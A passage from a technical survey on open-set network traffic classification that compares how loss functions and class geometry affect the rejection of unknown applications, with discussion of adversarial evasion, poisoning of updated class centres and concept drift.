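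Sharma and colleagues had credited the good rejection to the metric losses, and they had written down in advance a test that could refute this. They removed every metric loss from the embedding and checked whether prototype rejection still beat softmax. It did, and it improved:

| Training | AUROC of prototype rule | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| With metric losses | 0.919 ± 0.033 | 0.341 |
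| Without metric losses | 0.949 ± 0.011 | 0.252 |

The AUROC gain of 0.030 is slightly smaller than the standard deviation of the runs with metric losses, so the experiment is good evidence that these losses did not help but weaker evidence that they did harm.

To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues measured class separation in five variants of the model as the mean cosine between flows of the same class minus the mean cosine between flows of different classes. This measure had a correlation of −0.88 with AUROC and +0.84 with the false-accept rate, so the variant that separated the known classes best was the worst at rejecting unknown applications. Their explanation is that spreading the known classes apart covers more of the sphere than a more collapsed embedding does, so an unknown flow is more likely to land near some prototype.

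They caution that with five variants, the p-values reach only about 0.05 to 0.08, and that the variants differ in more than their geometry, so separation may only be correlated with the cause. With five points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.88 runs from about −0.99 to 0.01.

The explanation is also doubtful on geometric grounds. With at most twelve known applications on a 256-dimensional sphere, the regions around the prototypes cover almost none of the sphere, however widely they are spaced. Crowding could matter only if the encoder confines all flows, known and unknown, to a few directions, and the published measurements do not test whether it does.

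The metric losses may also have led the encoder to drop features that the known classes did not need but that would have appeared in the unknown applications. Short training may have contributed too. Most of the main runs stopped after fifteen passes through the data, while validation scores were still rising, and a network trained with fewer losses may learn faster.

### Removing center loss from an image classifier

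Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, ran a similar test on center loss itself, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes. A small network computed the rejection score from Mahalanobis distance, the highest cosine similarity to a class centre and softmax entropy. Ray trained this network with house numbers and random noise as sample unknown inputs, so the 50 classes from CIFAR-100 were the only unknown inputs of a kind it had not seen.

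| Training | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC: house numbers | AUROC: CIFAR-100 classes | AUROC: noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With center loss | 93.40% | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Without center loss | 93.11% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

Center loss made the labels slightly more accurate but rejection slightly worse. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters make it harder to detect inputs that lie between them, or that they distort the covariance matrix used to compute Mahalanobis distance.

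The table comes from a single training run of each version. Over five runs with center loss, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the gain of 0.0117 is only about 1.4 standard deviations. A version with center loss trained without house numbers detected them slightly better than the version trained on them, with an AUROC of 0.922 against 0.916, which suggests similar noise.

### Experiments in which separation helped

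Other image experiments suggest that separating known classes does help. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that unknown inputs tend to lie between known classes. A fox shares features with cats and dogs, so its embedding should fall between theirs. If the cat and dog centres are 67° apart, a fox halfway between them is about 34° from each, but if they are 87° apart, it is about 44° from each and easier to reject.

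Their method, CIDER, scales embeddings to length 1 and adds two losses. The compactness loss is a softmax over cosines to the class prototypes. The dispersion loss pushes the class prototypes $\mu_i$ apart directly, averaging first over the other classes $j$ and then over all classes $i$:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\; \log\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{j \neq i}\; e^{\mu_i \cdot \mu_j/\tau}\Big)$$

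The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, so the closest pairs of prototypes dominate the sum. The table shows the resulting angles with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. The last column shows how much further unknown images lie from their nearest prototype than known images do, averaged over five collections.

| Training loss | Angle between prototypes | Angle from known images to own prototype | Extra angle for unknown images |
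|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

CIDER's clusters are 12° further apart than those of the supervised contrastive loss but hardly tighter, and unknown images lie about 13° further from them. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and nearest-neighbour scoring for both methods, the average false-accept rate was 47% for CIDER and 60% for the supervised contrastive loss.

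Ming and colleagues also trained with each loss alone on CIFAR-100. Dispersion without compactness was useless, with 2% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.541. Adding dispersion to compactness left accuracy at about 75% and had mixed effects on AUROC:

| Unknown images | Compactness only | Compactness and dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.858 | 0.963 |
| House numbers | 0.913 | 0.952 |
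| Textures | 0.872 | 0.904 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 0.845 | 0.830 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.796 | 0.734 |
| Average | 0.857 | 0.877 |

The average gain of two points comes entirely from LSUN. Without LSUN, the average is 0.857 for compactness alone and 0.855 for both losses. The label "compactness only" is also imprecise, because a softmax over prototypes already pushes embeddings away from the other classes.

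*Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix* (2022) fixes the classes as far apart as possible before training. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, this improved every measure of detection when the unknown images were house numbers. When they were scenes from Places365, it improved AUROC but not the false-accept rate.

Bahavan and colleagues varied how strongly training pulls each image towards its class by using label smoothing, which weakens the pull. They applied more smoothing to images already clearly in their own class and less to ambiguous ones. The resulting clusters were tighter and further apart.

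Separating the known classes had a small effect on detecting unknown ones. The largest gain was a relative 4.7%, from 64.5 to 67.5 points of area under the OSCR curve. In the 96 AUROC comparisons on bird, car and aircraft images, most changes were below 1%, and detection got worse in nearly a quarter. Accuracy on the known classes also rose in most cases, so the gains may not have come from the separation.

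### Accuracy as a competing explanation

Sharma and colleagues concluded that an objective for telling known classes apart hinders the detection of unknown ones. This seems to contradict an earlier finding by Vaze and colleagues that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also detect unknown ones better.

Vaze and colleagues offer calibration as the explanation. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. With unlimited data, a calibrated classifier minimises softmax loss, so a classifier that generalises better should also be better calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better warning. However, calibration only concerns predictions on inputs from known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still be highly confident about an application it has never seen.

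Accuracy and class separation can also change independently. Adding the dispersion loss to CIDER changed average AUROC but hardly changed accuracy, and center loss raised accuracy but lowered AUROC in Ray's run. Vaze and colleagues raised accuracy by training longer and distorting the images in more varied ways, which may teach a network more features. Sharma and colleagues changed the losses instead, and they did not run their planned comparison of known-class accuracy with each loss removed. Their model that was better at rejecting unknown classes may also have been more accurate, in which case the two findings would agree.

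### Neural collapse and detection

Neural collapse maximises compactness and separation together, so if the argument from empty space is right, more collapsed networks should detect unknown inputs better. Harun and colleagues report that in a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the layers with stronger collapse detected unknown images better, with a correlation of 0.77. But later layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways, so collapse may not be the cause.

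Their controlled comparisons are more informative. They added a projector of two small layers after the encoder, fixed its weights in an evenly spaced arrangement, and scaled its output to length 1. They then changed one design choice at a time. They used the energy score to detect unknown images and averaged the false-accept rates over eight collections of them. A lower collapse measure means the classes are tighter relative to the distance between them.

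| Projector | Collapse measure | Error on known classes | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.393 | 12.6% | 65.1% |
| Trainable instead of fixed weights | 0.498 | 15.1% | 74.0% |
| Output not scaled to length 1 | 0.579 | 12.7% | 68.9% |
| One layer instead of two | 0.375 | 12.9% | 87.4% |
| Wider layers | 0.320 | 13.5% | 69.7% |

Scaling the output strengthened collapse and improved detection with little change in accuracy, which fits the argument. But the last two versions collapsed more strongly than the standard one and were worse at detecting unknown images, so detection does not depend on the degree of collapse alone.

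Harun and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the encoder's embeddings spread out, while the projector after it still collapses. This lowered the false-accept rate from 67.5% to 65.1%. The improvement is small, but it suggests that detection may work best when the encoder keeps varied information and only the last layers compress it.

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse destroys information, compressing embeddings so strongly that networks fail to detect some unfamiliar inputs with simple geometric structure. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites work by Haas and colleagues as showing that embeddings close to collapse harm detection, while Harun and colleagues cite what appears to be the same work as showing that collapse helps.

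In the earlier paper *Large Class Separation is not what you need*, Lu, D'Ascenzi and colleagues (2023) trained a network to judge whether two images show the same class, then used it without further training to detect unknown classes in other collections. Training losses that separated "same" pairs more strongly from "different" pairs gave worse detection, but with too little separation the features stopped being useful.

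They then used a hinge loss, which is zero for a pair once its score is correct by a chosen margin. This raised average AUROC from 0.699 to 0.711 when the known and test images shared a style, but lowered it from 0.649 to 0.641 when they didn't. The loss separated two kinds of image pair, not the known classes of a classifier, so the result mainly concerns how well features transfer to new data.

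### Does distinguishing compactness from separation resolve the conflict?

The measure that Sharma and colleagues used combines the tightness of the clusters with the distance between their centres. Two quite different embeddings can therefore get the same value:

| | Embedding A | Embedding B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine within a class | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean cosine between classes | 0.3 | 0 |
| Class separation as measured | 0.6 | 0.6 |
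| Angle from a typical flow to its centre | 18° | 39° |
| Angle between two centres | 71° | 90° |
| Angle from an input halfway between them to each centre | 35° | 45° |

In embedding A, an input halfway between two classes is about twice as far from a centre as a typical known flow. In embedding B it is barely further away, so a threshold that accepts most known flows would probably accept it too. The correlation of −0.88 therefore cannot show whether tight clusters or distant centres caused the harm.

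The results still disagree despite this distinction. Converting the CIDER angles into the measure used by Sharma and colleagues gives about 0.51 for softmax, 0.64 for the supervised contrastive loss and 0.83 for CIDER. As the measure rose, detection of unknown classes improved on images but worsened on traffic.

A better explanation may be that the effect depends on where the unknown inputs land:

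| Where an unknown input lands | Effect of moving the centres apart | Effect of tighter clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between two centres | Further from both, so easier to reject | Allows a stricter threshold |
| On the centre of a known class | None | None |
| In a direction unrelated to any known class | Little, since it is already far from every centre | Little |

An encoder trained on cats and dogs may place foxes between them, while one trained on network traffic may place an unknown application on top of a known one because it ignores the features that distinguish the two. A loss that tightens clusters by discarding features can move unknown inputs from the third row of the table to the second. This would explain why the same kind of loss helps in one experiment and hurts in another, but no experiment here measured both the discarded features and the embedding geometry.

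### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would set compactness and the distance between centres independently, on one encoder and one collection of traffic. The centres can be fixed before training. With $C$ known classes and unit vectors $e_0, \dots, e_C$ at right angles to one another, let

$$\mu_i = \sqrt{\rho}\; e_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; e_i$$

Every pair of centres then has a cosine of exactly $\rho$. Values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 put the centres 90°, 76° and 60° apart. The training loss can be a version of center loss that costs nothing within a radius $r$. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between embedding $i$ and its own centre, the loss is

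$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(0,\, \theta_i - r)^2$$

Because the centres are fixed and distinct, this loss cannot collapse all classes onto one point, so it needs no softmax term, which would keep tightening the clusters. Radii of 5°, 15° and 25° would give nine combinations. The radius only sets an upper limit on the spread of the training flows, so the experimenter would have to measure the actual spread on test flows.

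CESNET-QUIC22 has roughly a hundred applications, enough to leave out ten different groups in turn. Test flows should come from servers absent from training, since that was the only split that mattered on this collection. With three training runs for each combination and group, the experiment needs 270 encoders. Sharma and colleagues report a training time of about a thousand seconds for theirs, and at that rate the experiment would take about 75 hours of computing. Using more groups matters more than repeating runs, because more runs on the same three applications give little evidence about other applications.

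Each encoder would need three measurements: the false-accept rate at 95% known acceptance, the accuracy on known classes, and the accuracy of a linear classifier trained, with labels, to tell the left-out applications from the known ones. The last shows whether the embedding still contains the information needed for rejection, whatever the distances are. The competing accounts predict different results:

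| Account | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Spread-out classes crowd the space (Sharma and colleagues) | At a fixed radius, false accepts rise as the centres move apart |
| Unknown inputs fall between classes (Ming and colleagues) | At a fixed radius, false accepts fall as the centres move apart |
| Compression discards features | The linear classifier gets worse as the radius shrinks, whatever the angle between centres |
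| Accuracy is what matters (Vaze and colleagues) | Among encoders with equal accuracy, neither radius nor angle changes false accepts much |

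## Unknown inputs that resemble known classes, and known classes that change

A distance rule assumes that known flows stay near their class centres and that unknown ones land elsewhere. Some unknown services look so much like a known one that their flows land near its centre, and an attacker can try to do this deliberately. Known traffic can also drift away from its centre, so the rule rejects flows it should accept.

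### Services that look like other services

*Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* shows how rejection fails when unknown traffic naturally resembles known traffic. Its data come from Tor, I2P, FreeNet and ZeroNet, four networks that hide their users' identities. Each carries five to eight types of service, such as browsing, chat and file transfer. The researchers left out one service at a time, trained on the rest and tested on all of them. They used random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and rejected a flow if its highest class probability fell below a threshold.

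The table gives macro-F1 for XGBoost, followed by the average confidence that the study reports for known and unknown flows.

| Network | All services known | One service unknown, no rejection | One service unknown, with rejection | Confidence on known flows | Confidence on unknown flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 78.5% | 56.4% | 64.9% | 81.2% | 67.7% |
| I2P | 88.8% | 46.1% | 46.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
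| FreeNet | 95.9% | 63.6% | 66.3% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| ZeroNet | 89.8% | 66.4% | 69.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% |

Without rejection, some of the fall is unavoidable because every unknown flow gets a wrong label. Rejection should recover much of the loss, but on I2P it recovered none. The classifiers were slightly more confident about unknown flows than known ones on I2P and FreeNet, so no confidence threshold could have worked well there.

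Flows from an unseen service were often mostly labelled as a single known service. When video was left out on FreeNet, 88% of its flows were labelled as browsing. On I2P, 83% of peer-to-peer flows were labelled as file transfer, and on ZeroNet, 89% of audio flows were labelled as chat. These are the strongest cases, not averages. The pattern was weaker on Tor, where 55% of peer-to-peer flows were labelled as video and 40% of voice calls as chat.

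Tor had the least accurate classifier for known services but gained the most from rejection. Vaze and colleagues found the opposite on images, where more accurate classifiers were also better at rejecting unknown classes. Four networks are too few to overturn that finding, but they show that a classifier can be excellent on known services and nearly useless at detecting new ones.

The study attributes the absorption to similar behaviour, but it doesn't measure similarity separately from the misclassifications. Some of the pairs, such as peer-to-peer traffic and audio on ZeroNet, are not obviously alike. High confidence from a decision tree shows only that a flow falls on the same side of the learned cut-offs as a known service. The flow could still lie far from that service's flows, in which case a distance rule would reject it, but the study did not test such a rule.

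*Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to distance rules for unknown inputs that overlap with a known class. The method adds random noise to a trained network's weights and measures how much its predictions change. Predictions changed more for known inputs than for unknown ones. But the scores overlapped where the classes did, and Zhao and colleagues had to train further classifiers on the inputs that the score had already flagged. They also chose their settings using a fifth of the samples from each unknown class, and a system facing a new attack would not have such samples.

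### Attackers who imitate a known class

An unknown application's embedding falls near a known centre only by accident, but an attacker may try to put one there deliberately. Image researchers have studied a related problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Some researchers hoped that compact classes would make such inputs harder to produce.

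Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis center loss:

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - \mu_y^* \rVert^2$$

Pang and colleagues used center loss with the centres $\mu^*$ fixed before training, as far apart as possible, which makes the softmax term unnecessary. With ten classes and centres 10 units from the origin, every pair of centres is 14.9 units apart. They argued that packing the training examples densely around each centre would give the network enough nearby examples to learn stable decisions.

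They tested the loss on CIFAR-10, letting the attack change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps:

| Training loss | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| Softmax + center loss | 92.8% | 4.3% |
| Max-Mahalanobis, random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% |
| Max-Mahalanobis, evenly spaced centres | 92.7% | 24.8% |

Ordinary center loss gave almost no protection even in this first test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later tested thirteen published defences, including the new loss, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They designed attacks for each defence and circumvented all of them, reducing the accuracy of the Max-Mahalanobis network to below 0.5%. Pang and colleagues had described their own attacks as adapted to the loss, but Tramèr and colleagues disagreed.

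*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reached the same result with a fixed set of four attacks. The Max-Mahalanobis network classified 0.00% of altered images correctly, compared with the published 31.4%. The network from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa et al., 2019), which used another loss built on class prototypes, scored 0.28% instead of the published 32.32%.

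Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, gave much better results. In Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy on altered images was 44.04% with adversarial training alone and 43.48% when it was combined with the Max-Mahalanobis loss. The combined network was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 80.9% against 87.1%. The two networks may differ in other ways, but there is no sign that the loss helped.

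These experiments tested the labelling of images rather than the rejection of unknown traffic, but they reveal a weakness that distance rules share. The Max-Mahalanobis network gives each image the label of the nearest centre, so tiny changes that moved an image's embedding closer to a different centre changed its label. Forming compact clusters from unaltered training inputs doesn't limit how far an embedding moves when its input changes slightly. A rejection threshold helps only if the altered input's embedding stays outside the other cluster.

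### Imitation in traffic and malware

An attacker can alter traffic less freely than images, because the altered flow must still work. *NetGuise* (2026) reports that moving traffic out of its own class is easier than moving it into a chosen one, which should favour a rule that rejects traffic fitting no known class.

Generic disguises such as random padding, dummy packets and rounding packet sizes to multiples of 128 bytes also barely affected accuracy in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, though they added 8% to 17% to the traffic. Accuracy fell substantially only with constant-rate sending or padding every packet to the maximum size, and both used 2.28 times the bandwidth. However, none of these methods was designed to fool this particular classifier, and the tests measured whether it labelled traffic correctly, not whether it rejected traffic as unknown.

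*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) simulates deliberate imitation by shifting the features of 15,000 attack flows towards the average benign flow, although a real attacker might be unable to produce such flows.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) reports the most direct test of a distance rule, an attack on both a malware classifier and CADE, which scores samples by their distance to class centres. An altered sample counted as a success only if the classifier called it benign and CADE scored it as no more unusual than the 500th most unusual sample of one month. The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the training data and could add features to a program but not remove any.

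Against the classifier alone, the attack's success rate on Windows malware rose from about 78% to between 96% and 100% as the permitted changes grew. Against the classifier and CADE together, the success rate eventually fell, so moderate changes worked better than the largest ones. Very large feature values resembled nothing in the training data, so CADE's encoder placed those samples further from the benign centre, which made them easier to detect by distance.

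Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, found a similar trade-off for monitors that track a malware classifier's outputs in aggregate. Small changes to the malware barely affected the warning signal, while larger ones raised both the signal and the evasion rate.

CLAD has not been tested this way. Wilkie and colleagues leave its behaviour under adversarial attack and with noisy training data to future work, and warn that class centres can be sensitive to both. CLAD may be more exposed to attack than most methods because it already places zero-day flows close to the benign centre, so an attacker would not have to move them far.

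### Known traffic that drifts

Applications change their protocols, servers move and networks get busier. When such changes make a trained model less accurate, researchers call them concept drift. In a distance-based classifier, drift means that the embeddings of known flows no longer cluster around the stored centre of their class.

A simple case shows how quickly this matters. Suppose a class forms a round, normally distributed cluster in two dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A threshold at distance 2.45 from the centre accepts 95% of its flows. If the whole cluster then moves while the stored centre stays put, the false-alarm rate rises:

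| Distance the cluster moves | Known flows rejected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 42% |

Tighter clusters can make drift cause more false alarms. If training halves the spread of the class and the designer halves the threshold to match, a drift of 1 unit is two standard deviations instead of one, and the false-alarm rate is 42% instead of 13%. Center loss would avoid this only if it also halved the effect of the drift on the embedding, and it has no direct way to do that because it trains only on existing traffic.

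Traffic studies rarely measure drift well. Sharma and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of the four-week CESNET-QUIC22 collection and tested on each later day. Macro-F1 rose slightly, from 0.768 to 0.791. They do not claim that their classifier resists drift, because six days of testing is too short to show any. Temporary network problems had little effect. Adding 25 milliseconds of jitter, which is random variation in packet timing, lowered macro-F1 by 0.025, and losing 5% of packets lowered it by 0.011.

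### Moving to a new network

Moving a classifier to a different network is a harsher test. Sharma and colleagues trained an encoder on one of their two collections and applied it, unchanged, to the other, which shares only three classes with the first: streaming, conferencing and gaming. They then replaced the class centres with the average embeddings of a few labelled flows from the new network. The table gives macro-F1.

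| Labelled flows per class | Trained on CESNET, tested on 5G | Trained on 5G, tested on CESNET |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.344 |
| 5 | 0.676 | 0.416 |
| 25 | 0.712 | 0.516 |
| 100 | 0.743 | 0.539 |

Without new labels, the classifier scored 0.246 in one direction and 0.286 in the other, worse than the score of about 0.33 expected from random guessing among three equally common classes. Streaming was the only class it still recognised to any useful extent. Five labelled flows per class raised the first score to 0.676 but the second only to 0.416.

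Sharma and colleagues report that five flows recovered 91% of the deficit in the better direction, but that figure is the score with five flows divided by the score with a hundred. Measured from the starting score of 0.246, five flows gave 87% of the improvement that a hundred gave. In the other direction, they gave 51%.

The result comes from three classes and one training run, and the way categories were matched between the collections is debatable. Sharma and colleagues ran no other method in this test, and they suggest decision trees might transfer better. They also did not measure rejection on the new network. If the old centres cannot identify known traffic there, a threshold around them would probably be just as unreliable.

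### Updating and adding centres

Averaging the embeddings of a few labelled flows can also add a class the classifier has never seen. The encoder stays unchanged, so this takes only one pass through the network per flow, whereas a softmax classifier needs further training.

Averaging more flows gives a more accurate class centre. If flows typically lie a distance $r$ from the true mean of their class, the average of $k$ independent flows typically lies about $r/\sqrt{k}$ from it. This distance is about $0.45r$ for five flows and $0.1r$ for a hundred, so the first few flows bring most of the improvement. But five flows are too few to set a separate threshold for the class.

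Extra labels can't make up for a poor encoder. Within the 5G collection, macro-F1 was 0.502 with one labelled flow per class and 0.505 with a hundred. The centres were already about as good as they could be, but the encoder placed some flows near the wrong ones. Adding a centre for an unseen service would fail in the same way if its flows overlapped with those of a known service, because the two centres would nearly coincide and the nearest-centre rule would split the flows almost arbitrarily.

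The designer then has to retrain the encoder on data that includes stored examples of the old classes, as Liu and colleagues did for their drone classifier.

### Updates that absorb an attack

Labelling flows takes a lot of work, so a system might instead update each class centre using the flows it has just accepted. The centres could then follow slow drift without new labels, but any attack the system had wrongly accepted would also shift them.

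Suppose the system repeatedly recomputes a centre as the mean of the accepted flows, and accepts flows within 2 units of it. A share $p$ of these flows are attacks at the edge of the accepted region, all on the same side, while the genuine flows stay where they were. The centre moves a distance $c$ and settles where

$$c = p\,(c + 2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

If 1% of the flows are attacks, the centre moves 0.02 units, and at 10% it moves 0.22. At 50% it moves the full 2 units, and in practice further, because the rule would by then be rejecting genuine flows, which would increase the share of attacks. An attacker would therefore find it hard to move the centre of a common class such as benign web browsing, but could easily outnumber the genuine flows of a rare application.

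Having people check the labels reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Yang, Lie and Papernot also studied a malware detector that retrains on the samples its drift detector ranks as most unusual. In their simulation, analysts labelled every sample correctly, but the attacker could submit harmless programs containing a chosen pattern, so that the retrained classifier would associate the pattern with harmless software.

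Adding more of these programs sometimes backfired and moved samples with the pattern further from the benign centre. This happened because CADE has to reconstruct each sample from its embedding, so it needs to keep the programs apart, and there is little room near the centre. Yang, Lie and Papernot expect this effect to be strongest in small embeddings. Their Windows results broadly agree, but on Android malware the distance grew more with 128 dimensions than with 8.

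*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested a detector that regularly realigns its embedding with recent samples, few of which have labels. Training it on deliberately altered versions of both old and recent samples cut the success rate of one attack from 28.6% to as low as 3.2%.

For a traffic classifier, a cautious design would keep the original centres and have an analyst check any class whose updated centre has moved more than a set distance from the original. Sudden changes also need an analyst. If an application's flows move past the threshold overnight, the rule rejects them all, so an update based on accepted flows leaves them out. Their distance from the centre doesn't distinguish a new version of the application from a new attack.
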